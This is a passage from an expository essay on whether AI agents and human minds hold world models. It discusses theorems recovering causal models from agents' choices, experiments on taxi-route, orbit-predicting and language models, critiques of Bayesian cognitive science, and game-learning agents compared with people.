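If an agent responds correctly to every intervention, an observer can recover the relations among hidden variables from only one kind of decision. This result isn't trivial, though one could object that such an agent has causal knowledge almost by definition, and the condition is indeed extremely demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases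 and how the diseases affect symptoms. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer kinds of change to know only part of the causal graph.

### Reaching many goals

Lake and colleagues wanted a Frostbite player who could take up new goals, which is different from coping with a changed game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to reach many goals in a world that stays the same.

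Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

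Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. An observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 0.23 of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 10 sub-goals, and within 0.07 if it can handle 100. The estimate is also within 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if it does so on goals with 1,000 sub-goals.

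The proof offers the agent a choice. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot must push the door ten times, coming back to it after each try. Before it starts, it presses a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times. If it presses blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, blue is the better bet, with a 62 per cent chance of success. When *r* is 3, red is better, with a 65 per cent chance. An observer who sees the robot switch to red at 3 can divide 3 by the ten pushes and estimate that the door opens with probability 0.3. More pushes allow a finer estimate, and a less reliable robot may switch slightly too early or too late.

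Richens and colleagues compare their procedure, which infers a model from goals and actions, with inverse planning, which infers a goal from a model and actions.

They tried a simplified version on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved at about the predicted rate as the agents managed longer goals.

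Some agents don't need such a model. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly. An agent with longer-term goals may also remain ignorant of rare events, because they hardly affect its success.

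### What an agent can reach its goals without knowing

An agent could reach every goal as well as possible without knowing which of two simultaneous things causes the other. Suppose the captain can sail between several harbours, each with its own mixture of air pressures and needle readings. To plan a voyage, she needs to know how often each combination of pressure and reading occurs in each harbour. Her plans are the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, because both causal models can give the same frequencies.

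The direction matters once somebody tampers with the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude from this that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in it.

The goal-seeking agent has some causal knowledge, because it knows what its own actions do. If the captain could push the needle, she would have to learn that pushing it doesn't bring a storm. But she could remain ignorant of the effects of changes she can't make herself. The list of new goals for Frostbite is therefore a weaker test than it seems, because a player could achieve all the goals that concern only the game by knowing what each move does, without knowing which things on the screen cause which. Tilting the box of bouncing balls is a better test of whether a system has learned the causes at work.

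### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If a robot presses each button with some probability, an observer can still estimate P from the button it presses more often, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, the robot could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The estimate is less precise than for a robot that never chooses at random. In one of Cifuentes's examples, the true probability is 0.35, there are 20 tries and δ is 0.2. The observer estimates 0.30, but could have estimated 0.25 or 0.35.

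Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough. For example, a perfect robot might have to choose between the sticky door opening on the next push and the door failing to open several times in a row. The robot prefers three failures, which have a probability of 0.7³, or about 0.34, to one opening, which has a probability of 0.3. But it prefers one opening to four failures, which have a probability of about 0.24. An observer who knows only these two preferences can work out that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

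The result about hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that such an agent has to make only one informed choice, between the red and blue buttons, and can then act at random. With unlimited time, it will find the door by chance and push it often enough. It may reach its goal without ever knowing that it has.

This result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world and on having no time limit. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an agent that saw nothing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. So the extension gives little reason to think that a robot with poor sensors and a deadline must have a good model.

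### Encoding a model and using one

Somebody may be able to calculate a model from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't use that model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's way of choosing encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. In the door example, the observer gets 0.3 by noticing where the choices switch and dividing by ten. The observer would get the same number from a robot with a stored list of which button to press for each *r*, although 0.3 appears nowhere in the list. Like Li and colleagues' table of moves for noughts and crosses, the list is not a model.

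Such lists work only on a small scale, however, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with *n* that no machine could store an answer for each. An agent that does well on nearly all of them must work out its choices from something more compact, and the probabilities of what follows each action are an obvious candidate. The best evidence that an agent uses a model is therefore that it can achieve a wide range of goals. Recovering a probability from a few of its choices adds little evidence, since a list could produce the same choices.

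If somebody oils the door, a robot that plans from a stored probability can update all its choices by changing that one number, while a robot with a list of stored answers must relearn every entry. Neither theorem covers this case, because one assumes that the probabilities never change and the other assumes that the agent is told about any change. Yet Ying and colleagues consider this kind of revision essential to a world model.

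Recovering a model from behaviour has some advantages over probing activations. The same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, and it isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't supply knowledge the agent lacks, as a powerful probe might. It also recovers the effects of actions, which the probes of the Othello network left out. But even a correct causal graph isn't enough to answer every counterfactual question, so a perfectly adaptable agent could still lack a "world model" in the strong sense.

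### Two routes to the same corner

Nobody can test an agent on every possible goal. It is more practical to look for contradictions in its behaviour, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* does. For example, if two routes lead to the same street corner, the same onward routes must be possible after both.

Checking only whether a network's next step is legal can miss serious failures. The paper describes a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

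The researchers therefore measure compression and distinction. To measure compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the network allows the same continuations after both. To measure distinction, they take two sequences that lead to different states and check whether the network identifies which continuations are possible after only one of them.

They applied these measures to networks trained on directions for routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from the shortest routes between places, another from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. For all three, nearly 100 per cent of predicted next turns were legal. The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, even for pairs of places not in its training data.

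The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a small probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Valid trips without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
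| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The routes in the first network's training data averaged about 40 turns, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn should disturb about a third of trips. The success rate fell by nearly that much, which suggests the network could rarely recover from even one detour.

These networks show that a model can have a "world model" in the weak sense without having one in any stronger sense. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the first network's activations nine times out of ten, but the network's behaviour didn't fit any consistent account of how the streets connect.

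The third network is harder to judge. It distinguished different places almost perfectly and completed 74 per cent of trips even when three quarters of its turns were random, presumably because its training routes wandered widely. But it allowed different continuations after equivalent routes about half the time. The compression measure is strict, since one discrepancy between two routes counts as a failure, and these failures did little harm on detours. Still, they were more than scattered errors. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the network's directions, they had to include streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

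The paper reports a similar inconsistency in eight language models from 2023 and 2024, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it treated them alike only 21 per cent of the time. The highest score on this second test was 53 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

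### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them.

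Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. To find out what the transformer had learned, they gave it small amounts of data from new tasks and looked at how it filled in the rest. A learner that already represented positions, velocities and masses should extend the data in line with Newton's laws.

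One task was to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and didn't include distance at all. When a simple learner received the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time. (Networks trained on Othello moves also tended to generalise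 by which moves were legal, rather than by the whole board.)

This method tests how a network learns a new task, so it could miss knowledge in the activations that further training doesn't use. It is still the right test for someone who hopes to use the network for a new task. It also doesn't show what the network learned instead, since predicting an undisturbed orbit doesn't require a notion of force.

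*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own vector, initialised at random. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal map of space, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. The network could hardly work out a force that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

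Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of gravitational force. Under Newton's laws, the last two of a series of closely spaced positions are enough to determine the next one, so the restriction makes a force-based solution easier to find. The assumption that only recent positions matter is very general, but the researchers already knew the answer when they chose it.

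Like the two causal models of the barometer, the two solutions make different predictions only when something interferes. If a passing object knocked a planet off course, a network that fitted one ellipse to the whole history should mispredict the planet's new path, while one that calculated the force from the latest positions should soon predict it correctly again.

### Pulleys

Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people imagine machines at work. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted the method for language models. They described systems of ropes and pulleys in TikZ, a programming language for drawing diagrams, and gave the models only the code. In some experiments the models had to estimate or compare mechanical advantage, which is how much a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

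The first two experiments used Claude 3 Opus, two versions of GPT-4 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the first, the models gave the right mechanical advantage for 23 to 26 per cent of diagrams, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, even though some pulleys only redirected the rope. Irrelevant details such as ceiling height mostly did not affect the estimates. The models seem to have relied on the sensible rule of thumb that more pulleys make lifting easier.

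In the second experiment, the models compared a working system with one whose parts lay in random places. Both systems had the same number of pulleys, so counting them wouldn't help. The models picked the working system 81 per cent of the time on average, though their explanations were often wrong. For example, GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys.

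The third experiment, in May 2025, used pairs of systems that looked properly connected, but in one system of each pair, pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had to say which system would move the weight with less force. They were right 51 per cent of the time on average, and success on a pair didn't predict success when the researchers swapped left and right.

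This is the most direct of the three tests of causal knowledge, because the answer depends on what happens when someone pulls the rope. But the models had to work out the layout from drawing code before they could reason about forces, and a mistake at either stage would give the wrong answer. Robertson and Wolff didn't give people the same code for comparison. Language models in late 2026 are also far more capable than the ones tested, so the scores are not a reliable guide to current models.

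### Why the proofs and the failures are compatible

The theorems show what an agent must know if it is reliable across a wide enough range of goals or changes, but none of the systems in these experiments was that reliable.

The taxi networks show this most clearly. On a fixed street map, a given turn from a given corner always leads to the same place, so every P is 0 or 1. The error formula in the theorem about goals then gives zero, so a network that met the theorem's condition would have to encode the whole map exactly. The taxi networks plainly didn't encode it exactly, so they had to fail at some goals, and the detours exposed related failures. They had also learned only one kind of task, getting from one place to another.

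The orbit network took no actions and had no goals, and nobody changed the forces on its planets during training. Its forecasts were nearly perfect, but forecasting undisturbed orbits is a single task that requires only ellipses. The language models in the pulley experiments weren't reliable even on the first question.

A high score on a familiar task doesn't establish that either theorem applies, and failure doesn't prove that a system has no model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have learned how its world works and still plan badly. A probe could then find knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. Behaviour is better evidence when the goals and changes are more varied and less like the system's training, so performance in unfamiliar games is more informative than any number of accurate taxi routes.

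## Do human minds meet the criteria?

People aren't reliable enough to meet the conditions of those theorems either, since nobody makes nearly optimal decisions after every change to the world. Yet Tenenbaum, Lake and their colleagues set demanding criteria for the strong sense of "world model" because they believe that human minds meet them. Other psychologists have long disputed this.

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism", the practice of working out the ideal solution to a problem while ignoring how the mind tackles it. They wanted theories that connected the ideal solution (Marr's computational level) with the mind's actual process (his algorithmic level). Other critics argued that a close match between a Bayesian model and people's answers was weak evidence for the model, because researchers could adjust such models to fit almost any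 answers.

### Room to adjust

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) discusses a model of why objects seem to move more slowly when they are hard to see. The model assumes that people expect most things to move slowly, and that they rely more on this expectation, called a prior, when visibility is poor. Its designers admitted having no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move even faster in poor visibility. Two defenders answered that a different prior, with more probability at high speeds, would fit that result too.

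Researchers can adjust the goal they assume people are pursuing just as easily. Football goalkeepers usually dive before they can see where a penalty is going, although they would save more by waiting. One study called this optimal because conceding a goal feels worse after standing still than after diving. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers did wait, researchers could call that optimal too.

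Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that this criticism misrepresents why researchers build Bayesian models and doesn't compare the approach with specific alternatives. They argued that an optimal solution helps explain behaviour by its purpose. Bowers and Davis answered that, in practice, researchers still treat a successful model as evidence that people are nearly optimal.

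Marcus and Davis (2013) made a similar complaint about a model of communication that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. A listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker refers to one of them with the single word "blue", and the listener has to bet on which one. The blue square is the better bet, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

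The model assumes that speakers choose among the words that fit an object in proportion to how specific those words are:

P(word | object) ∝ 1 / number of objects the word fits

For the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A listener who hears "blue" applies Bayes' rule. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the speaker means the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. Frank and Goodman measured the real prior by experiment, and their model predicted people's bets almost perfectly.

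Marcus and Davis objected to the rule for choosing words. Under standard decision theory, a speaker should use the best word every time. Such a speaker would never say "blue" for the circle, so a listener who hears "blue" should bet everything on the square, and that prediction fits people's bets badly. They also objected to the instructions for people in the speaker's role, who had to divide 100 dollars between the words they might use. "Circle" received 67 per cent of the money, but Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would have chosen it if simply asked for a word.

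Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied that their work on communication had used the same rule throughout. Frank (2014), in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, wrote that the model had no parameters fitted to the data. He had already used the rule in 2009, with an earlier model and a large separate dataset, and at least two groups had repeated the experiment with very similar results. He thought the remaining complaint was that he and Goodman had tested the model on only one task.

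In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accepted the point about the rule but kept their wider objection. Some Bayesian models assume that people give the most probable answer, others the median, and others an answer chosen in proportion to its probability. Nobody has a principle for deciding which rule applies. The model for one experiment on how infants generalise from squeaky toys included four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, and over 7,500 models that a theorist could have built from them.

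Frank and Goodman had not tailored their rule to the data, so their model was a poor example of the problem. The wider objection is fair, but it weakens claims that people are optimal more than claims that they have generative models. A decision rule describes how people turn beliefs into answers, so a listener could use a strange one and still have a good model of how speakers choose words.

A badly chosen prior is more serious, because the prior is part of the model. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem from the position of somebody's favourite line. Their model assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favourite, and it seemed to fit people's guesses. Marcus and Davis checked an online collection of favourite passages and found that the favourite was usually a poem's first or last line. A model that includes this makes very different predictions,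 so the original fit doesn't show that people had an accurate model of favourite lines.

Researchers can reduce this problem by setting their assumptions in advance, as Sobel did when he showed children that blickets were rare or common. They can also test one Bayesian model against another. Holyoak and Lu (2011), in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition*, argue that such comparisons have produced much of the progress on causal learning.

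### Too many possibilities

A model that fits people's answers may still describe a calculation that no brain could carry out. Six variables can form over three million causal graphs, and ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *One and Done*). The usual answer is that minds only approximate Bayes' rule.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that this is not enough. They consider the task of finding the most probable explanation, which is the assignment of true or false to each hypothesis that is most probable given the observations. A doctor considering thirty diseases, any number of which a patient might have, faces over a billion combinations. The task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of hypotheses grows, and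 most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, however low.

Approximate methods still often run quickly, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on favourable cases. A theory of the mind should therefore specify which cases people can handle. For instance, the task becomes manageable if the causal graph is close enough to a tree, with few interlocking loops. The barometer graph, in which one cause has two separate effects, is about as easy as possible. Kwisthout and colleagues propose such limits to improve Bayesian models, which they expect to remain useful.

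Tenenbaum's proposal that people build a small model for each question fits this advice, because small models need less calculation. But people must first pick out the relevant variables from everything they know, which is itself hard. In the experiments on tug-of-war commentaries, a language model picked out the variables.

### Answers from a few samples

Minds might also save effort by drawing a few samples from the posterior instead of calculating all of it. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, and the better one has a probability of 0.7 given the evidence. A person who calculated this would always choose that answer and be right 70 per cent of the time. A person who answered from one sample would be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Taking the majority of three samples would raise this only to 61 per cent.

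Suppose each sample takes a second, a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer loses a point. The best number of samples depends on how long it takes to act on each decision.

| Samples per decision | Right answers | Points per hour if acting takes 2 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 192 | 52 |
| 3 | 61% | 164 | 63 |
| 5 | 63% | 139 | 65 |
| 7 | 65% | 120 | 63 |

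Vul and colleagues show that, under a range of reasonable assumptions, it makes sense to trust a single sample and move on to the next decision when acting is quick. A person who makes many rather careless decisions may therefore be using their time well.

People's answers often vary as this account predicts. In one experiment, over a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories, then classified new ones. The proportion who put a new object in the first category almost exactly matched the Bayesian probability that it belonged there. But each person seemed to classify seven test objects using only one or a few rules, rather than weighing all the possible rules.

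Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had noticed something similar in the 2006 study that asked about poems, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They showed that the apparently optimal predictions were averages over many people, each of whom might know only a few examples. They argued that if two samples per person can explain the data, the sampling theory and the Bayesian theory are different theories.

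The two theories differ as accounts of what happens in one person's head, but someone who draws even two samples in the right proportions must have something that generates them, which could be a generative model. It is harder to explain how a mind could get samples from a posterior. Suppose a story contains ten independent facts, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true. Rejection sampling would need about ten billion runs for each one it kept. There are much better methods, but the results that Kwisthout and colleagues describe imply that none is fast in every case. *Approximating Bayes* (Levy, 2025) examines three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference by doing some other computation, and finds problems with all of them.

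### Mistakes about physics

If people predict events by counting the outcomes of simulations, they should not rate two events together as more likely than either one alone. For example, a ball can't hit a box and then fall off the table in more simulations than it hits the box. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found that people break this rule. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked for the probability of either a single event or two events together. The sixty people in the first experiment consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of its events alone. A second experiment, with 180 people, ruled out several alternative explanations.

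Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy and already knew it from problems about people and their occupations. Drawing only a few samples can't fully explain it. Suppose the single event has a probability of 0.6 and the pair 0.5, and a person runs five new simulations for each question. The pair will come out ahead by luck about 26 per cent of the time, but the single event will do so about 50 per cent of the time, so the average answers should still be in the right order.

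The first evidence for the conjunction error came from scenes with only two objects, which always interacted in the same way. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* tested several other kinds of scene and found the error in only some of them.

*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports two more kinds of failure. People routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted important events in the wrong order. An ordinary physics engine would make neither mistake, because it keeps track of every object at every step.

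Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the parts of a scene they think are relevant. Suppose a rolling ball might knock a block off a ledge. Someone asked whether the block will fall may leave the ball out of the simulation, so nothing pushes the block. Someone asked whether the ball will hit the block and the block will fall will include the ball, and the two events together may then seem more likely than the fall alone. This is a conjunction error, and Bass and colleagues built a model of partial simulation and tested it on such errors. Partial simulation would also reduce calculation. But people may then use different models to answer two questions about the same scene, so their answers can contradict each other.

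Marcus and Davis found another difficulty when they applied Battaglia and colleagues' tower model to a balance beam, which follows the same physics as a tower. A beam tips towards the side where weight times distance from the pivot is greater, so one weight four steps out tips the beam against three equal weights one step out. With any reasonable amount of noise, the model predicted that people would always judge correctly which way the beam would tip, but children and many adults just count the weights.

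*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* describes similar contrasts. People can stack dishes in elaborate arrangements but have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. Perhaps they have a good model of balance but don't use it when a question looks like a school exercise. If so, the physics engine hypothesis could still be right, but people wouldn't apply their model to every question it could answer.

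Some questions, such as whether water will stay in a sealed bottle, don't require a simulation. Davis and Marcus argue in *Causal generative models are just a start* (2017) that a physical model can be a set of constraints. They say that many inferences about other people also work without a detailed causal model, and that nobody knows how people make them so reliably when most of the relevant information is missing. A constraint can still be part of a causal model, since someone who knows why the water stays in the bottle also knows what would happen if somebody took the cap off.

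### Judging a game before playing it

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people think about games they have never played. They made 121 variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules, including some in which a player who completes a line loses. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, saw an empty board and estimated the chances of a draw and of the first player winning.

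The researchers explain the answers with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It simulates a whole game between two players who look only one move ahead. Each player scores the possible moves by how much they advance its own goal and block the opponent's, and usually picks a move with a high score. The model simulates about six such games and bases its estimate on the results.

Collins and colleagues used each person's two estimates to calculate the average payoff that the person expected for the first player. The table gives R² for each model's predictions of these payoffs.

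| How the imagined players choose moves | R² |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer: one move ahead, with some randomness | 0.81 |
| The same, without the randomness | 0.53 |
| Expert Gamer: about five moves ahead, with better judgement of positions | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in strong game programs | 0.60 |
| Completely random moves | 0.47 |

People disagreed enough that no model could be expected to score much above 0.82. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also work out the result of perfect play, which explained 0.62 of the variation in people's estimates. The estimates were therefore sensible, but shallow simulation predicted them better than the correct answers did. The Intuitive Gamer was also about 700 times faster than the Expert Gamer.

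This is some of the best evidence that people can use a model for new goals without practice. It also addresses part of the complaint about flexibility, because the researchers compared simpler and more sophisticated versions of one model on many games. However, they chose the number of simulations to match how much people's answers varied. People also had the rules in front of them, so unlike a newcomer to Frostbite, they didn't have to discover how the games worked.

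### The criteria that people meet

The case that people have causal models is strong. The experiments with puppets and colliding balls support it, and the complaints about flexibility hardly apply to them because their results don't depend on the exact choice of a prior or a decision rule. People can also learn from a few examples and take up new goals quickly, at least in small, simple settings.

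It is harder to show that people's models are properly probabilistic. Bowers and Davis describe a blood test for a cancer that affects 0.5 per cent of the people tested. The test detects 99.5 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 5 with cancer and about 10 without it test positive, so a positive result means a one-in-three chance of cancer. In one study of a similar problem, 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's accuracy, as if the rarity of the disease didn't matter. Four-year-olds did take account of how rare blickets were, but they had watched the blocks being tested, while the doctors had only percentages.

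The best evidence that people have rich causal models comes from studies of everyday physics, simple devices, other people's goals and easy games. Researchers chose most of these tasks, and Marcus and Davis are right that a similar task can give a very different result. The evidence doesn't suggest that anyone has a single consistent model covering all these domains, and Tenenbaum doesn't claim that anyone does.

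The strong view is most successful at Marr's computational level, as an account of the problems people solve and roughly what their answers should be. According to Bowers and Davis, a mind's procedures count as Bayesian only if it stores priors, estimates likelihoods and multiplies the two for at least some of the alternatives. The experiments don't show that people do this. They suggest that, at the algorithmic level, people combine a few quick simulations of part of a scene with simpler rules. A neural network of the kind connectionists propose might do the same. In 2012, Bowers and Davis found little or no evidence that neurons perform Bayesian calculations. A definition of "world model" that required complete simulations or consistent probabilities would therefore exclude people.

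## Do machines learn unfamiliar worlds as people do?

Most people can form a rough model of an unfamiliar video game within minutes, even though their models of the world may be patchy. Ying and colleagues propose testing machines on the same ability with "novel games", in which nobody tells the player what the objects do, which rules govern them or how to win.

A good player of these games will sometimes make a move just to learn something, such as touching an unfamiliar block to see what happens. Ying and colleagues also want some rules to change partway through, so that the player's old model stops working. Other games should share a hidden principle, such as gravity, so that learning one helps with the next. Ordinary people must be able to learn all of the games, because otherwise a designer could defeat any machine with arbitrary rules, and the machine's failure would be no evidence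 about whether it learns as people do.

Besides the final score, they would measure how quickly a player improves within a limited number of attempts, where it explores, and what it has understood about the rules. They describe an existing test, AutumnBench, that separates learning from winning. The player first explores a small world with no goal, such as one where adding a grey block lowers a balloon. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, spot an event that breaks the rules, and plan.

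A fixed set of games would not work for long, because once developers have practised on a game, or a walkthrough has entered a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Ying and colleagues therefore want a process that keeps producing new games by changing the board, rules or aim of existing ones, or by combining two of them. Language models could write the variants, and people would check that they are playable.

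They acknowledge the objection that a system might adapt to new games without any world model, by reacting to patterns it has picked up from many other games. Winning a novel game quickly shows that a system adapts, but more evidence is needed to show how it does so.

### An agent that infers the rules

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA), a game player built directly on the strong view.

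EMPA describes each game in a small language called VGDL. A description states how each kind of object moves, such as at random or towards the player, and what happens when two kinds touch, such as one pushing or destroying the other. It also states when the player wins or loses, which is always when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero. With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

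If θ is a description, *s* the states EMPA has seen and *a* the actions it has taken, then

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(s | θ, a) × P(θ)

Every description has the same prior, so EMPA's inductive bias comes from what the language can and can't express. The likelihood splits into separate factors for movement, collisions and the end of the game. EMPA can therefore learn what red blocks do on contact without reconsidering how green ones move. It also assumes that the same collision has the same effect every time, so it can learn a lot from a single collision.

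EMPA explores by planning to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch each other. To win, it simulates sequences of actions in its most probable model and counts intermediate steps, such as reaching a key, as progress.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess from a picture that something was dangerous. They measured

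efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins only two levels in the same number of steps scores 0.0008.

On 79 of the games, EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people. Double DQN, an improved version of the network that did poorly at Frostbite, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and hadn't won the others after a million.

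EMPA needed planned exploration as well as the right language to do well at many games. When the researchers made its exploration largely random, it failed badly at those games, because random moves rarely fetch a key and then reach a door.

Tsividis and colleagues don't present Double DQN as a serious theory of how people learn, since it starts with no knowledge. The bigger limitation is that they gave EMPA a list of the objects and their positions, and used games written in EMPA's own language, so the true rules were always among its hypotheses. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well if the true rules were not among them. They also point out that EMPA could easily take on new goals, such as losing as fast as possible, but they didn't test this.

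### Reasoning models in the same games

Five years later, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared EMPA with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Tenenbaum is a co-author of both papers. The human data came from 32 adults who had learned VGDL games in a brain scanner. Each played six games, with nine levels per game and one minute per level.

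Eight reasoning models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from DeepSeek, played the games as text. Each turn, the model received the colour and position of every object, and it could reread its earlier moves and reasoning. The prompt contained general hints about such games but not the rules. The models' weights stayed fixed, so whatever they learned about a game was in their input text.

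The main measure was the number of steps a player took before first winning a level. The researchers calculated how far, on average, the models' figures would have to shift to match the spread of people's, with zero meaning a perfect match. They used logarithms, so a shift from 10 steps to 20 counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

| Player | Distance from people's discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps for each later win |
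|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models (range of eight) | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero, a network that learns its own model and plans with it | 3.22 | – | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28, and only DeepSeek V4-Flash was further from them than EMPA. This weakens the case for EMPA as the best account of how people learn games, but the measure can include only levels that a player won. The smallest Qwen model solved 11 per cent of levels and still came closer to people's times than EMPA, which solved 64 per cent. V4-Flash had the least human-like times of the eight but the second-highest solve rate. How closely a player's discovery times match people's therefore doesn't show how much it discovers.

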